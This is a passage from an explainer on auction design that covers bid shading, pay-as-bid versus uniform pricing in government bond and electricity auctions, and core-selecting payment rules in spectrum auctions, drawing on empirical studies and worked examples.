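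First-price payments also avoid several of VCG's faults in package auctions. A supplier can't improve its price by bidding under two names, since each name receives only what it asks for. If the buyer finds the cheapest combination of bids, no losing group has offered it a better deal. If the computer finds a combination that costs 1% too much, the buyer overpays by 1%, but the error doesn't distort individual payments as it would under VCG.

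### The cost of shading

But first-price auctions are more complicated for bidders, who have to estimate the competition. Those with better data or software have an advantage. PPC Land notes complaints that advertising's switch to first-price auctions only moved the secrecy from the exchanges' price floors to the buyers' shading algorithms. In procurement, a supplier that bids on dozens of packages has to choose a profit margin for each.

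Shading can also give the item to the wrong bidder, even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose one bidder's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100, and a stronger rival's anywhere between $0 and $200. The stronger bidder faces less competition and so shades more. In equilibrium, a weaker bidder who values the item at $80 bids about $46 and beats a stronger bidder who values it at $100 but bids only about $43. A second-price auction would have given the item to the stronger bidder. The value lost this way is limited in equilibrium, at least for a single item.

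A seller may accept some misallocation because it gives weaker bidders a reason to take part. Akbarpour and Li cite a 2011 study of US Forest Service timber auctions by Susan Athey, Jonathan Levin and Enrique Seira, which found that sealed bidding attracted more small bidders than open auctions did. Small bidders also won more often in the sealed auctions, which could bring in more revenue.

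## Discriminatory and uniform pricing of many identical units

Most governments that sell bonds use discriminatory (pay-as-bid) pricing, uniform pricing, under which all winners pay the same price, or both. *Sovereign Debt Auctions with Strategic Interactions* (Alves Monteiro and Fourakis, 2025) cites a 2023 survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which 40 of 41 countries used auctions to sell debt. Of those 40, 15 used discriminatory pricing, 12 used uniform pricing and 13 used both.

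Neither discriminatory nor uniform pricing is strategy-proof. Vickrey's multi-unit rule is, and its worst faults shouldn't arise with bonds, because an additional bond is rarely worth more to a bidder than the previous one. Yet the three groups in the survey account for all 40 countries, so none of them uses Vickrey's rule.

### Holding back demand

Bidders shade every bid under discriminatory pricing, but under uniform pricing they hold back on later units, which economists call demand reduction.

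Suppose two units are for sale and the price is the highest rejected bid. Bidder 1 values each unit at 10, and bidder 2 values each at 8. The table shows what bidder 1 gains by bidding truthfully for both units or for only one.

| Bidder 2 offers | Bidder 1 offers | Gain, uniform-price | Gain, multi-unit Vickrey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 10 and 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 and 8 | 10 and 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 and 0 | 10 and 10 | 4 | 12 |
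| 8 and 0 | 10 and 0 | 10 | 10 |

If bidder 2 wants both units, bidder 1 should bid truthfully under either rule. If bidder 2 bids for only one, bidder 1 should still bid truthfully under Vickrey's rule, but not under uniform pricing. Under uniform pricing, bidder 1 can then have one unit for nothing or two for 16, so the second unit effectively costs 16, more than the 10 it is worth. Under Vickrey's rule, the second unit costs 8 in both cases, because winning it doesn't change the price of the first.

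If the bidders know each other's values, the uniform-price auction has at least two equilibria. In one, both bid truthfully, bidder 1 wins both units and the seller collects 16. In another, each bids for only one unit and the seller collects nothing. This outcome is also inefficient, because bidder 2 wins a unit that bidder 1 values more. *Bidding Behavior in Multi-Unit Auctions* (2016), a report on an experiment with two bidders and two units, notes that uniform-price auctions generally have several equilibria of this kind, as Robert Wilson first showed in 1979. Predicting the bids therefore requires knowing which equilibrium the bidders will settle on, as well as solving for the equilibria.

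Discriminatory pricing rules out the zero-revenue equilibrium. If each bidder offered next to nothing for one unit, bidder 1 could win both units by offering slightly more. Bidder 2's offer of 8 deters this under uniform pricing, where bidder 2 never has to pay it, but under discriminatory pricing bidder 2 would have to pay the 8. Competition should therefore push bidder 1's offers up to about 8 for each unit, giving the seller about 16.

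When bidders don't know each other's values, discriminatory pricing can also misallocate units. With two bidders and two units, a bidder's higher offer only has to beat the rival's lower one, while its lower offer has to beat the rival's higher one. Bidders therefore tend to shade their first offer more than their second. Suppose bidder A values the units at 10 and 7, and bidder B values them at 8 and 3. Total value is highest, at 18, if each gets one unit. But if A offers 5.5 and 5, and B offers 4.8 and 2.5, A wins both units and total value is only 17.

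### The theory on each side

In the example with known values, discriminatory pricing raises at least as much as uniform pricing. But Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues (2014), in *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions*, show that in general either format can raise more money or create more value, depending on what bidders want and know. Discriminatory pricing often does better when bidders are alike. For example, it raises more on average when all bidders have the same information and their value for a further unit falls by the same amount with each additional unit. The paper treats the choice between the formats as an empirical question.

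Pycia and Woodward (2026) make a stronger case for discriminatory pricing in *A Case for Pay-as-Bid Auctions*. They prove that a discriminatory auction has only one equilibrium in which bidders don't randomise, so the seller needn't worry about bidders settling on a bad one. They also show that the seller maximises revenue by disclosing how much it will sell, which isn't always true under uniform pricing, and that a well-designed discriminatory auction raises at least as much as a uniform-price one. Their formula for equilibrium bids applies when bidders all have the same information.

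Milton Friedman's case for uniform pricing, which he first put to Congress in 1959, starts from the opposite assumption, that specialist dealers know more than other investors about what a bond will fetch. Friedman thought that discriminatory pricing would drive the other investors away. Suppose a bond is equally likely to be worth 96 or 100, and the dealers know which and bid close to that value. A pension fund that doesn't know might bid 97. If the bond is worth 100, the dealers outbid the fund. If it is worth 96, the fund wins and overpays by 1. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse. Under uniform pricing, the fund can bid 101 for a modest quantity, be sure of winning, and pay the price set by the dealers' bids.

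*How to Sell Debt (But Not Money)* (Daripa, 2026) confirms this argument in a model where bonds are worth the same to everybody. If uninformed bidders face any entry cost, discriminatory pricing keeps them out, while uniform pricing has equilibria in which some of them take part and make a profit. They can do so only while informed bidders still set the price. In 2001, India's central bank introduced uniform pricing for its auctions of short-term loans to banks. It dropped uniform pricing within a year, when its governor was worried about the number of bids at very high rates.

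Treasuries usually also protect small investors by letting them submit non-competitive bids, which name a quantity but no price. Under discriminatory pricing, these investors pay the average of the winning bids. Friedman's argument therefore matters most for investors who are too large for non-competitive bids but not as well informed as the dealers. *A Walrasian Theory of Sovereign Debt Auctions with Asymmetric Information* (Cole, Neuhann and Ordoñez, 2018) finds that when some investors know much more than others, governments pay higher interest on average under discriminatory pricing, but the rate varies more under uniform pricing.

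### Strategy-proof in the large

Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish gave another argument for uniform pricing in *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (2019). They ask whether a bidder's gain from misreporting disappears as the number of bidders grows. An auction is strategy-proof in the large if, for any small amount ε, truthful bidding satisfies

E[uᵢ(vᵢ, b₋ᵢ; vᵢ)] ≥ E[uᵢ(b, b₋ᵢ; vᵢ)] − ε

for every alternative bid b once the market is large enough. The other bids, b₋ᵢ, are independent draws from a single probability distribution. The condition has to hold for every distribution that gives each possible bid some chance, so it is more demanding than an approximate equilibrium, which allows for only one. A bidder doesn't need to know the right distribution to bid well.

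Suppose 500 units are for sale and the auctioneer receives 1,000 bids, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The price will be about 0.5, and neighbouring bids are about 0.001 apart. Under uniform pricing, a bidder who wants two units and values each at 0.9 could drop the second bid and lower the price of the first unit by about 0.001, but would lose a profit of 0.4 on the second unit. Demand reduction is profitable only if the second unit is worth barely more than the price, and then the bidder gains at most about 0.001.

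Under discriminatory pricing, the same bidder earns nothing by offering its true value of 0.9 and almost 0.4 per unit by offering slightly more than 0.5. More bidders make the price easier to predict but don't make a truthful bid more profitable. Azevedo and Budish therefore classify uniform pricing as strategy-proof in the large and discriminatory pricing as not. *Demand reduction in multi-unit auctions with varying number of bidders and units* (2014) supports their classification of uniform pricing, finding that demand reduction under it falls significantly when there are more bidders or more units.

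A uniform-price auction is manipulable, but if every bidder is small, truthful bidding is a good prediction without any equilibrium calculation. This weakens the claim that bids in manipulable auctions must be predicted by equilibrium analysis. In government bond auctions, however, bidders are often not small. Portugal's auctions between 2003 and 2020 drew an average of only 15 dealers for short-term debt and 18 for longer-term bonds, according to Alves Monteiro and Fourakis.

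### The US Treasury's trial

The US Treasury has used uniform pricing for all marketable securities since 2 November 1998, though its auctions are commonly miscited as an example of discriminatory pricing. Before the change, it had used discriminatory pricing for short-term bills since 1929 and for notes and bonds since the 1970s. The U.S. Treasury's *Sale and Issue of Marketable Book-Entry Treasury Bills, Notes, and Bonds* (1999) records the change, and Daripa confirms that uniform pricing is still the only format the Treasury uses.

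The change followed a six-year trial. In September 1992, the Treasury began selling all two-year and five-year notes at a uniform price and kept discriminatory pricing for three-year and ten-year notes as a comparison. Bidders in these auctions name a yield, the annual return they will accept, so a lower yield means a higher price. Yields change daily for reasons unrelated to the auction, so Malvey and Archibald (1998), in *Uniform-Price Auctions*, compared each auction's yield with the yield in the when-issued market, where dealers trade notes that the government has announced but not yet issued. The gap measures how much cheaper the notes were in the auction than in that market.

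The average gap fell from 0.41 basis points under discriminatory pricing to 0.20 under uniform pricing for two-year notes, and from 0.33 to 0.22 for five-year notes. Neither difference was statistically significant. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so the reduction for two-year notes would save about $210,000 a year on $10 billion of debt.

Malvey and Archibald put more weight on another comparison. The gap was reliably above zero under discriminatory pricing but not under uniform pricing, so they concluded that uniform pricing probably raised slightly more revenue. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because results varied more from one uniform-price auction to the next, and a noisier average is harder to distinguish from zero even if the true gap is the same.

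Friedman claimed in 1991 that the switch would save 75 basis points. The trial showed no sign of a saving that large, since the gap was less than half a basis point to begin with. However, when-issued prices reflect what traders expect to happen in the auction, so the gap could understate the benefit if uniform pricing attracted new buyers and raised all prices together.

The trial had a clearer effect on who won. The five largest competitive bidders' share of two-year notes fell from about 45% to 35%, and their share of five-year notes fell from 53% to 36%. Large customers of the dealers initially took a larger share, but some later went back to buying from dealers. Friedman had hoped that smaller investors would start bidding directly, but they did not. The five largest bidders still took more than a third of each issue, so they were large enough to affect the price.

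### Evidence from China and Japan

The US trial compared different periods, so changes in the market could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the pricing rules. Two Chinese state banks provided a better comparison by alternating between discriminatory and uniform pricing, without announcing an experiment. The China Development Bank did this from 2012 to 2014, and the Export-Import Bank from 2013 to 2015. Together they sold more than 300 bond issues worth about $291 billion. The China Development Bank held 139 uniform-price and 130 discriminatory auctions.

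Barbosa, De Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Auction Mechanisms and Treasury Revenue*, subtracted the previous day's market yield on similar bonds from each auction's average winning yield. They found no statistically significant difference in this spread between the formats, for either bank or for the two together. The choice of format was unrelated to the type of bond or to market conditions, and bidders were no more likely to take part in one format than the other.

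This is the best evidence available that the choice of pricing rule matters little for revenue, at least with the same bidders and safe, state-backed bonds. It is a weaker test of Friedman's argument, since an investor deterred by discriminatory pricing might not start bidding just because some auctions used a different rule, particularly if nobody had promised to keep it.

Japan's experience favours discriminatory pricing. In April 2007, its finance ministry switched its 30-year bonds from uniform to discriminatory pricing. Hattori and Takahashi (2021), in *Discriminatory versus uniform auctions*, found that the gap between the highest winning yield and the when-issued yield fell by 1.78 basis points after the switch. The gap did not fall similarly for 5-year, 10-year and 20-year bonds, which had used discriminatory pricing throughout. The measure probably understates the saving, because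 it uses the lowest price the government accepted, and many winners in a discriminatory auction pay more than that.

The reduction was larger when dealers' quotes before the auction were close together. This fits Ausubel and colleagues' finding that discriminatory pricing tends to do better when bidders are alike. But the main sample contains only 12 uniform-price auctions, and the result is only marginally significant once Hattori and Takahashi control for market volatility and the number of bids. The ministry also switched when the market for 30-year bonds had matured, which might have narrowed the gap anyway, although the result held when they controlled for trading conditions and issue size.

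Barbosa and colleagues report that earlier studies also reached mixed conclusions, but most often found that the two formats raise about the same revenue. Pycia and Woodward's 2023 draft offers a theoretical explanation for this pattern. Similar revenue is a sign that bidders offer less under discriminatory pricing.

### When the government decides how much to borrow

The studies so far treat each auction separately, but the pricing rule can also affect how much a government borrows. Portugal's debt agency announces a target before each auction and can sell a different amount after seeing the bids. Suppose investors offer 98 each for 100 bonds and 90 each for another 10. Under discriminatory pricing, selling the extra 10 bonds raises another 900. Under uniform pricing, all 110 bonds would sell for 90, so revenue would rise by only 100, from 9,800 to 9,900. Discriminatory pricing therefore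 makes extra borrowing more tempting. More debt makes default more likely, so investors who expect the extra borrowing offer less from the start.

Alves Monteiro and Fourakis built this into a model of the Portuguese economy. In a single auction, a cautious government prefers discriminatory pricing because its revenue varies less. Over many auctions, the temptation to borrow outweighs this advantage, and switching to uniform pricing benefits both the country and its lenders. The gain is largest in a crisis, when it is equivalent to a permanent 0.6% increase in consumption. The gain is calculated from the model, which assumes that each investor is too small to influence the price and so leaves out demand reduction. Portugal adopted uniform pricing for its long-term debt after its 2011 bailout.

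### Paying power stations what they bid

The same choice arises in electricity markets, where the bidders are sellers. Kasberger and Woodward (2025) note that both formats are used to decide which power plants will run. Under uniform pricing, the most expensive plant needed to meet demand sets the price for all of them. Wind farms and nuclear plants therefore earn large profits when gas is expensive, and critics propose paying each plant its own bid instead.

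Suppose a market needs 250 megawatts. A wind farm can supply 100 at no fuel cost, a coal plant can supply 100 at €40 per megawatt-hour, and a gas plant can supply the rest at €90. If all three bid their costs, consumers pay €22,500 an hour under uniform pricing and €8,500 under pay-as-bid pricing. But under pay-as-bid pricing, the owners of the wind farm and the coal plant would not bid their costs. They would try to guess the gas plant's bid and bid slightly below it. Most of the saving would disappear, as it does when bond dealers shade their bids.

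Wrong guesses also waste fuel. If the wind farm bids €89, the coal plant bids €80, and demand turns out to be only 100 megawatts, the coal plant runs while the wind farm stands idle, burning €4,000 of coal an hour unnecessarily. Under uniform pricing, a small wind farm can safely bid its cost and still receive the market price.

A large power company, by contrast, can gain under uniform pricing by withholding supply, the seller's version of demand reduction. Suppose it owns ten equal plants with costs of €40 per megawatt-hour, and the price is €60. If shutting one plant raises the price to €70, the company loses its €20 margin on that plant's output but gains €10 per megawatt-hour on each of the other nine. Pay-as-bid pricing would not remove this market power, since the company could raise the bids of all ten plants instead.

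## The case for core-selecting payment rules

A seller who finds VCG payments too low in a package auction can raise them without charging winners their full bids. A core-selecting auction, like VCG, accepts the combination of bids with the highest total, but it charges the winners enough that no losing group has offered the seller a better deal. The first-price package auction is also core-selecting, but designers usually prefer rules that raise payments no more than necessary.

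*Core-Selecting Auctions with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel and Baranov, 2010) compares several such rules in a small example. Two licences are for sale, East and West. Local bidder 1 offers 6 for East, local bidder 2 offers 8 for West, and a global bidder, who has no use for a single licence, offers 10 for both. The local bidders win because their offers total 14. Under VCG they pay 2 and 4, so the global bidder can complain that it offered 10 for licences that sold for 6. To rule out this complaint, the two payments must add up to at least 10.

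| Rule | Local bidder 1 pays | Local bidder 2 pays | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| VCG-nearest | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Proxy | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Proportional | 4.29 | 5.71 | 10 |
| First-price | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The three middle rows divide the same 10 in different ways. The VCG-nearest (or quadratic) rule, which Robert Day and Peter Cramton proposed, uses the division closest to the VCG payments. Bünz and colleagues describe it as the rule sellers use most often. The proxy rule simulates an ascending auction in which software raises each bidder's offer in small steps. The global bidder drops out at 10, when each local bidder has reached 5. The proportional rule scales both winning bids down by the same fraction.

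### What the seller gets in return

Day and Milgrom (2007) argue in *Core-Selecting Package Auctions* that designers should weigh truthful bidding against other goals, including a result that a government can defend in public.

Core-selecting rules also remove the seller's reason to exclude bidders. In the earlier example where VCG revenue falls to zero as bidder 3 offers more for a licence, the lowest core revenue stays at $2 billion. Day and Milgrom prove that this minimum never falls when bids rise, so a seller who charges the minimum can't gain by disqualifying a bidder.

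Core-selecting rules also make false names less rewarding. A company that posed as bidders 2 and 3 would have to pay $2 billion in total, the same as under its own name, whereas VCG would charge it nothing. Day and Milgrom show that, among auctions that accept the highest total bid, core-selecting auctions are the only ones in which a bidder can never use false names to earn more than it would under its own name in VCG.

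Core-selecting rules have these advantages, but unlike VCG, they do not always make truthful bidding best. Day and Milgrom show that a bidder who knew all the other bids would do best to subtract its VCG profit from each of its truthful package bids. It would still win and would pay its VCG payment. In the example, local bidder 1 would bid 2 and pay 2. By misreporting, a winner can therefore gain at most the difference between its core payment and its VCG payment, which is 2 for each local bidder under the VCG-nearest rule and 4 under the first-price rule.

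The total of these possible gains is smallest when total payments are as low as the core allows. VCG payments are always in the core when every bidder sees the items as substitutes. Whenever they are in the core, the lowest-revenue rules charge exactly those payments, so no bidder can gain by misreporting while the others bid truthfully.

Day and Milgrom base part of their case on matching markets, such as those that assign young doctors to hospitals. Matching schemes tended to last when they produced stable results, meaning that no doctor and hospital would both rather have been matched with each other. Those with unstable results tended to collapse, both in real markets and in laboratory experiments. Day and Milgrom predict that sellers would likewise abandon auctions whose results are far outside the core, but they had no experiment to confirm it.

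### Computing the payments

In principle, the auctioneer has to check every group of bidders for a possible objection. For each group C, the payments p must satisfy

Σᵢ∈W∖C pᵢ ≥ w(C) − Σⱼ∈C bⱼ

where W is the set of winners, w(C) is the highest total that C's bids could reach if nobody else took part, and bⱼ is the winning bid of bidder j, or zero if j lost. The winners outside C must together pay at least what their presence costs C. With only one winner outside C, and all the losers inside it, this is the VCG payment. The core extends the same principle to groups of winners, which is how it catches the two local bidders who jointly keep out the global one.

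Thirty bidders can form more than a billion groups, far too many to check one by one. Day and S. Raghavan devised a method that looks only for the constraints that matter. Combined with the VCG-nearest rule, it works like this:

1. Find the winning bids and calculate the VCG payments, which serve as the first proposal.
2. Lower each winner's bids by its current profit (its winning bid minus its proposed payment), and solve the problem of finding the best combination of bids again. If the new total is higher than the proposed payments, the bidders in the new combination can object.
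3. Add the constraint that would satisfy them. Find the lowest total payment that meets all the constraints so far and, among payments with that total, those closest to VCG.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody can object.

*Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, 2026) gives an example with three items, A, B and C. Three bidders win one item each with bids of 20. The losing bids are 28 for A and B, 26 for A and C, 23 for B and C, 41 for all three, and 10 for each item alone. The VCG payments are 10 each, for a total of 30, so the bidder who offered 41 can object. Raising the total to 41 as evenly as possible, while collecting at least 28 for A and B together, gives payments of 14 for A, 14 for B and 13 for C.

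Now another group can object. The bidder who offered 28 for A and B and the winner of C, who is already paying 13.67, would together give the seller 41.67. The winners of A and B must therefore pay at least 28 between them. With this second constraint added, the payments become 14, 14 and 13, and no further group can object.

The second step requires solving a hard problem each time, but modern software can usually solve it. In simulated auctions with 64 or 128 items and 250 or 500 bids, Prasad and colleagues found that computing VCG-nearest payments typically took 1.7 seconds, although the slowest case took almost nine minutes.

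### Letting the other bidder pay

The local bidders in the first example have a common interest in beating the global bidder, but each would like the other to pay for it. If the global bid B is higher than each local bid, the VCG-nearest rule charges local bidder 1

p₁ = (B + b₁ − b₂) / 2

where b₁ and b₂ are the local bids. Each dollar that local bidder 1 takes off its bid saves it 50 cents, and local bidder 2 pays the 50 cents instead. If local bidder 1 bids 3 instead of 6, it pays 2.5 instead of 4, and local bidder 2 pays 7.5.

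Local bidder 2 can do the same by bidding 4 instead of 8. It would then pay 4, leaving local bidder 1 to pay its full 6. But if local bidder 1 bids 2 and local bidder 2 bids 4, they offer only 6 together, and the global bidder wins licences that it values at 10 and the local bidders value at 14. The global bidder has no reason to shade, because if it wins, it pays the sum of the local bids regardless of its own bid.

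If all the bidders knew each other's values, the local bidders could avoid this mistake. They could bid 4 and 6, just enough to win if ties go to them, and neither could gain by changing its bid. Day and Milgrom show that every core-selecting auction has equilibria of this kind, with outcomes in the core for the bidders' true values. But bids of 2 and 8 are also an equilibrium, as are 6 and 4 and everything in between. The local bidders would have to settle on one equilibrium without talking to each other, and in a real auction they don't know each other's values.

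### The impossibility result

A core-selecting auction guarantees an outcome in the core only relative to the bids, not the bidders' true values. *On the impossibility of core-selecting auctions* (Goeree and Lien, 2016) proves that when values are private, any auction whose equilibrium outcome is always in the core for the true values must give every bidder the same profit as VCG. No such auction exists where VCG outcomes can fall outside the core.

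The proof starts from Ausubel and Milgrom's result that no core outcome gives a bidder more than its VCG profit. Core outcomes are also efficient. If bidders' values are independent, every efficient auction in which a bidder with no value for anything earns zero profit must give bidders the same average profit as VCG. A profit that never exceeds the VCG profit but equals it on average must be equal to it in every case, except those with zero probability.

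Goeree and Lien then calculate how much damage the VCG-nearest rule does in an example. Each local bidder's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the global bidder's anywhere between 0 and 2. All three values are independent. Suppose a local bidder with value v considers raising its bid b by a tiny amount ε. There are two effects:

- The higher bid turns a loss into a win with probability ε/2. In those cases the bidder pays its own bid and gains v − b.
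- The higher bid adds ε/2 to the payment if the local bidders were going to win anyway and the global bid is above b. The probability of this is half of the other local bid, b′, so the average cost is εE[b′]/4.

At the best bid these effects cancel out, so

b = v − E[b′]/2

Every local bidder therefore shades by the same amount, α, and bids zero if its value is below α. The average bid is (1 − α)²/2, so α = (1 − α)²/4. The solution is α = 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17. A local bidder with a value of 0.8 bids about 0.63.

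In this equilibrium, the VCG-nearest rule achieves 98% of VCG's total value but only 91% of its revenue, and its outcomes are on average 26% further from the true core than VCG's. Ausubel and Baranov independently found the same equilibrium and calculated that the side with the higher value wins 84% of the time. This is consistent with the 98% figure because most of the mistakes happen when the two sides' values are close.

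The global bidder benefits most, with its average profit rising from 0.29 under VCG to 0.47. The rule protects it from losing to local bidders who pay almost nothing, but it also leads local bidders to shade their bids, which lets the global bidder win more often and pay less. Each local bidder's average profit falls from 0.21 to 0.13.

Bünz and colleagues report that Day and Milgrom argued in 2013 that the auctioneer really wants an outcome in the core, as judged by the submitted bids. The auctioneer can then show that no group offered more than the winners paid, even if all the bidders bid below their true values. This lets the government defend the result, but it doesn't make the allocation efficient or raise revenue.

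### When local bidders have similar values

Goeree and Lien's numbers depend on the assumption that bidders' values are independent. Ausubel and Baranov point out that two local companies may plan to use the same technology in different regions, so a licence that is valuable to one is probably valuable to the other. In their model, the local bidders' values are identical with some probability and independent otherwise. The table gives the two extremes.

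| Rule | Revenue, independent values | Revenue, identical values | Higher-value side wins, independent values | Higher-value side wins, identical values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.58 | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| VCG-nearest | 0.53 | 0.52 | 84% | 83% |
| Proxy | 0.54 | 0.67 | 87% | 100% |
| First-price | 0.55 | 0.54 | 88% | 90% |

VCG charges least when both local bids are high. This happens more often when the local values are identical, so VCG revenue falls. The proxy rule does much better. It divides the payment equally unless one local bid is too low to cover half, so a local bidder can save money only by bidding less than the other.

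With independent values, a local bidder with a value of 0.3 therefore bids nothing under the proxy rule and hopes that the other local bidder has a high value, while one with a value of 0.8 bids 0.78. If the two values are identical, a bidder with a low value knows that its partner's value is also low and can't rely on the partner to pay, so both bid truthfully in the symmetric equilibrium. Under the VCG-nearest rule, they bid only two-thirds of their value.

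Perfect correlation is an extreme case, but the proxy rule also raises more revenue than VCG when values are identical half of the time (0.59 versus 0.54). The VCG-nearest rule, which is the one sellers use, still raises less than VCG in that case, at 0.52. The proxy rule also has worse equilibria when values are identical, including one in which one local bidder bids truthfully and the other bids nothing.

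The number of bidders also matters. When it takes more local bidders to beat the global bidder, each can rely more on the others' bids, and Ausubel and Baranov find that revenue and efficiency fall further below their levels under VCG. When several local bidders want the same licence, they bid more aggressively. A seller choosing between VCG and a core-selecting rule therefore needs some idea of how bidders' values are distributed and related.

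### A search through 366 rules

The core allows many ways to divide the payment among the winners, and Bünz and colleagues searched for a better rule than VCG-nearest. All 366 rules they tested collect the lowest revenue in the core, as calculated from the bids. Each rule picks the payments closest to a reference point, such as zero, the bids or the VCG payments, and can let some winners' payments move further from that point than others'. The researchers used software to find approximate equilibria for these rules in 29 versions of the local-global auction, and for a selection of them in a larger auction with eight items and six bidders.

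Seven rules beat VCG-nearest on efficiency, revenue and closeness to truthful bidding in all 29 small settings. All seven use the Shapley value, which rewards each participant according to its average contribution to the groups it could join. The Shapley value takes too long to compute in larger auctions, so Bünz and colleagues could not test these rules there.

A simpler rule did well in both. It takes the core payments that raise the least revenue and chooses the ones closest to zero, which makes the payments as equal as the core allows. In the example with bids of 6, 8 and 10, it charges the local bidders 5 each, as the proxy rule does. In a version of the larger auction where the smaller bidders' values were mostly high, it improved on VCG-nearest by 2.1% in efficiency and 4% in revenue, and bids were 36% closer to bidders' true values.

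The successful rules gave bidders with high values less reason to shade. Those bidders are more likely to be on the side that should win, so their shading does more harm. A local bidder can save money under the VCG-nearest rule by cutting its bid even slightly. But under the nearest-to-zero rule, a local bidder who bids 8 against a global bid of 10 saves nothing unless it cuts its bid below 5.

In the larger auction, VCG-nearest raised 8% more revenue than VCG when values were evenly distributed, and 37% more when the smaller bidders' values were mostly high. Its efficiency was 99.7% in the first case and 97.1% in the second. Goeree and Lien's theorem still holds in this auction, but their finding that VCG raises more revenue does not. In the second case, first-price payments raised 12.7% less revenue than VCG-nearest and were 2.7% less efficient. The results cover only two artificial settings,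 because computing the equilibrium for a single rule took about five days on a computer cluster.

### Using what the seller already knows

Goeree and Lien's proof allows for a bidder who places no value on anything in the auction, but a seller may know enough to rule this out. Prasad and colleagues design auctions for a seller who knows some limits on bidders' values before seeing the bids, and they show that such limits can make a strategy-proof core-selecting auction possible.

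Their starting point is the weakest-type auction, a variant of VCG. Where the VCG formula imagines that bidder i is absent, the weakest-type auction imagines that bidder i has the least competitive values the seller considers possible:

pᵢ = min W(v̂ᵢ, v₋ᵢ) − R₋ᵢ

Here v̂ᵢ ranges over bidder i's possible values, W is the highest total value, v₋ᵢ are the others' reports, and R₋ᵢ is, as before, the value the others get in the chosen allocation. If bidder i might value nothing, this is the ordinary VCG payment.

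Suppose the seller in the local-global example knows that East is worth at least 4 to local bidder 1 and West at least 6 to local bidder 2. If local bidder 1's value were only 4, the local bidders would still win, with a total value of 4 + 8 = 12. Local bidder 1 therefore pays this total minus local bidder 2's value, or 12 − 8 = 4. By the same calculation, local bidder 2 pays 6. The payments add up to 10, which is enough for the core, and neither bidder can lower its payment by shading.

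The limits are not always tight enough. In the three-item example, suppose the seller knows that B is worth at least 17 to its winner and C at least 15, but knows nothing about the winner of A. The weakest-type payments are 10, 17 and 15. The losing bidder who offered 28 for A and B can still object, so the winner of A must pay 11. The auction is no longer strategy-proof, but the total gain available from misreporting is only 1, compared with 11 under the ordinary VCG-nearest rule. Revenue rises from 41 to 43.

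Prasad and colleagues tested the idea on simulated auctions with up to 128 items and 1,000 bids. In only 2% to 4% of cases, the weakest-type payments were in the core when the VCG payments were not, so full strategy-proofness remained rare. But the limits reduced the gains from misreporting. With 16 limits per bidder, the new rules closed almost half the gap between the usual lowest core revenue and the winners' total value for the items. They also helped in the 7.5% of auctions where the lowest core revenue was zero because no losing bids competed with the winners.

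These simulations favour the method because Prasad and colleagues generated the limits from the bids, so the limits were always correct. If the seller believes that East is worth at least 4 to a bidder who values it at 3, that bidder could bid truthfully and win the licence at a loss. How to allow for such errors, and how bidders would behave in equilibrium, are open questions.

### The combinatorial clock auction

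Core-selecting rules have mainly been used to sell radio spectrum, usually as the last part of a combinatorial clock auction. In the clock stage, the auctioneer announces a price for each type of licence, and bidders name the package they want at those prices. The auctioneer raises the price of each type for which demand exceeds supply, until there is no excess demand. Bidders then submit sealed bids for as many packages as they like, within limits set by their earlier choices. The auctioneer chooses the winners from all the bids and calculates core payments, which can be well below the final clock prices.

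Bünz and colleagues cite a 2017 count of more than 15 such spectrum auctions, which raised over $20 billion. Prasad and colleagues list Australia, Canada, Denmark, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Portugal, Switzerland and the United Kingdom among the countries that have used core-selecting auctions for spectrum, though the list doesn't show how many of these regulators would choose the format again. The US Federal Aviation Administration planned to sell landing slots at New York's airports with the VCG-nearest rule, but a lawsuit by airlines stopped the sale.

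In 2019, Canada's regulator used a modified version of VCG-nearest in which winners of licences with higher reserve prices pay a larger share of the increase above VCG payments. Bünz and colleagues tested a similar rule in their larger auction and found that it performed almost exactly like VCG-nearest.

The clock auction has another weakness that doesn't depend on complements. Levin and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical?*, study the auction in a simple setting with identical items, where VCG payments should work well. They find a wide range of equilibria, including some in which bidders ask for more or less than they want, or try to harm their rivals. They trace this to how the auction separates who wins from what they pay, which leaves bidders making some choices that can't affect their own results.

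Such a choice arises in the earlier example of two identical items. Bidder 1 offers 12 for one item and 13 for both, while bidder 2 offers 12 for one and 20 for both. Each wins one item, with bidder 1 paying 8 and bidder 2 paying 1. If bidder 1 raises its offer for both items to 19, it still wins one item and pays 8, but bidder 2 now pays 7.

This would be risky in a single round of sealed bids, because an offer above 24 would win bidder 1 both items for 20, and they are worth only 13 to it. The clock stage can reveal enough about bidder 2's demand to make the higher offer safe. Bidder 1 earns 4 either way, so a model in which bidders care only about their own profit can't predict which offer bidder 1 will make.

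## Why predicting bids in manipulable auctions takes equilibrium analysis

Bidders in a manipulable auction base their bids on how they expect others to bid, so a rule change affects each bid both directly and through rivals' responses. Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification* that predicting the results of auctions that aren't strategy-proof requires studying them "in equilibrium" rather than "at truth".

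Predicting bids often takes more than one round of adjustment. Suppose again that a weaker bidder's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100, and a stronger bidder's anywhere between $0 and $200. They have been bidding truthfully in a second-price auction, and the seller switches to first-price rules. If each chooses the best reply to the other's old bids, both bid half their value, so the weaker bidder never offers more than $50 and the stronger one offers up to $100. But a stronger bidder who foresees this has no reason to bid above $50. If the stronger bidder never does, a weaker bidder who values the item at more than about $59 does best to offer slightly over $50 and win for certain. The stronger bidder then has to bid slightly higher still, and the bids gradually rise, as they did in GoTo's auctions of search ads.

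In equilibrium, neither bidder wants to adjust further. Here that happens when each bidder's highest possible bid is about $67, a figure none of the earlier steps produced.

### Deriving the first-price bid

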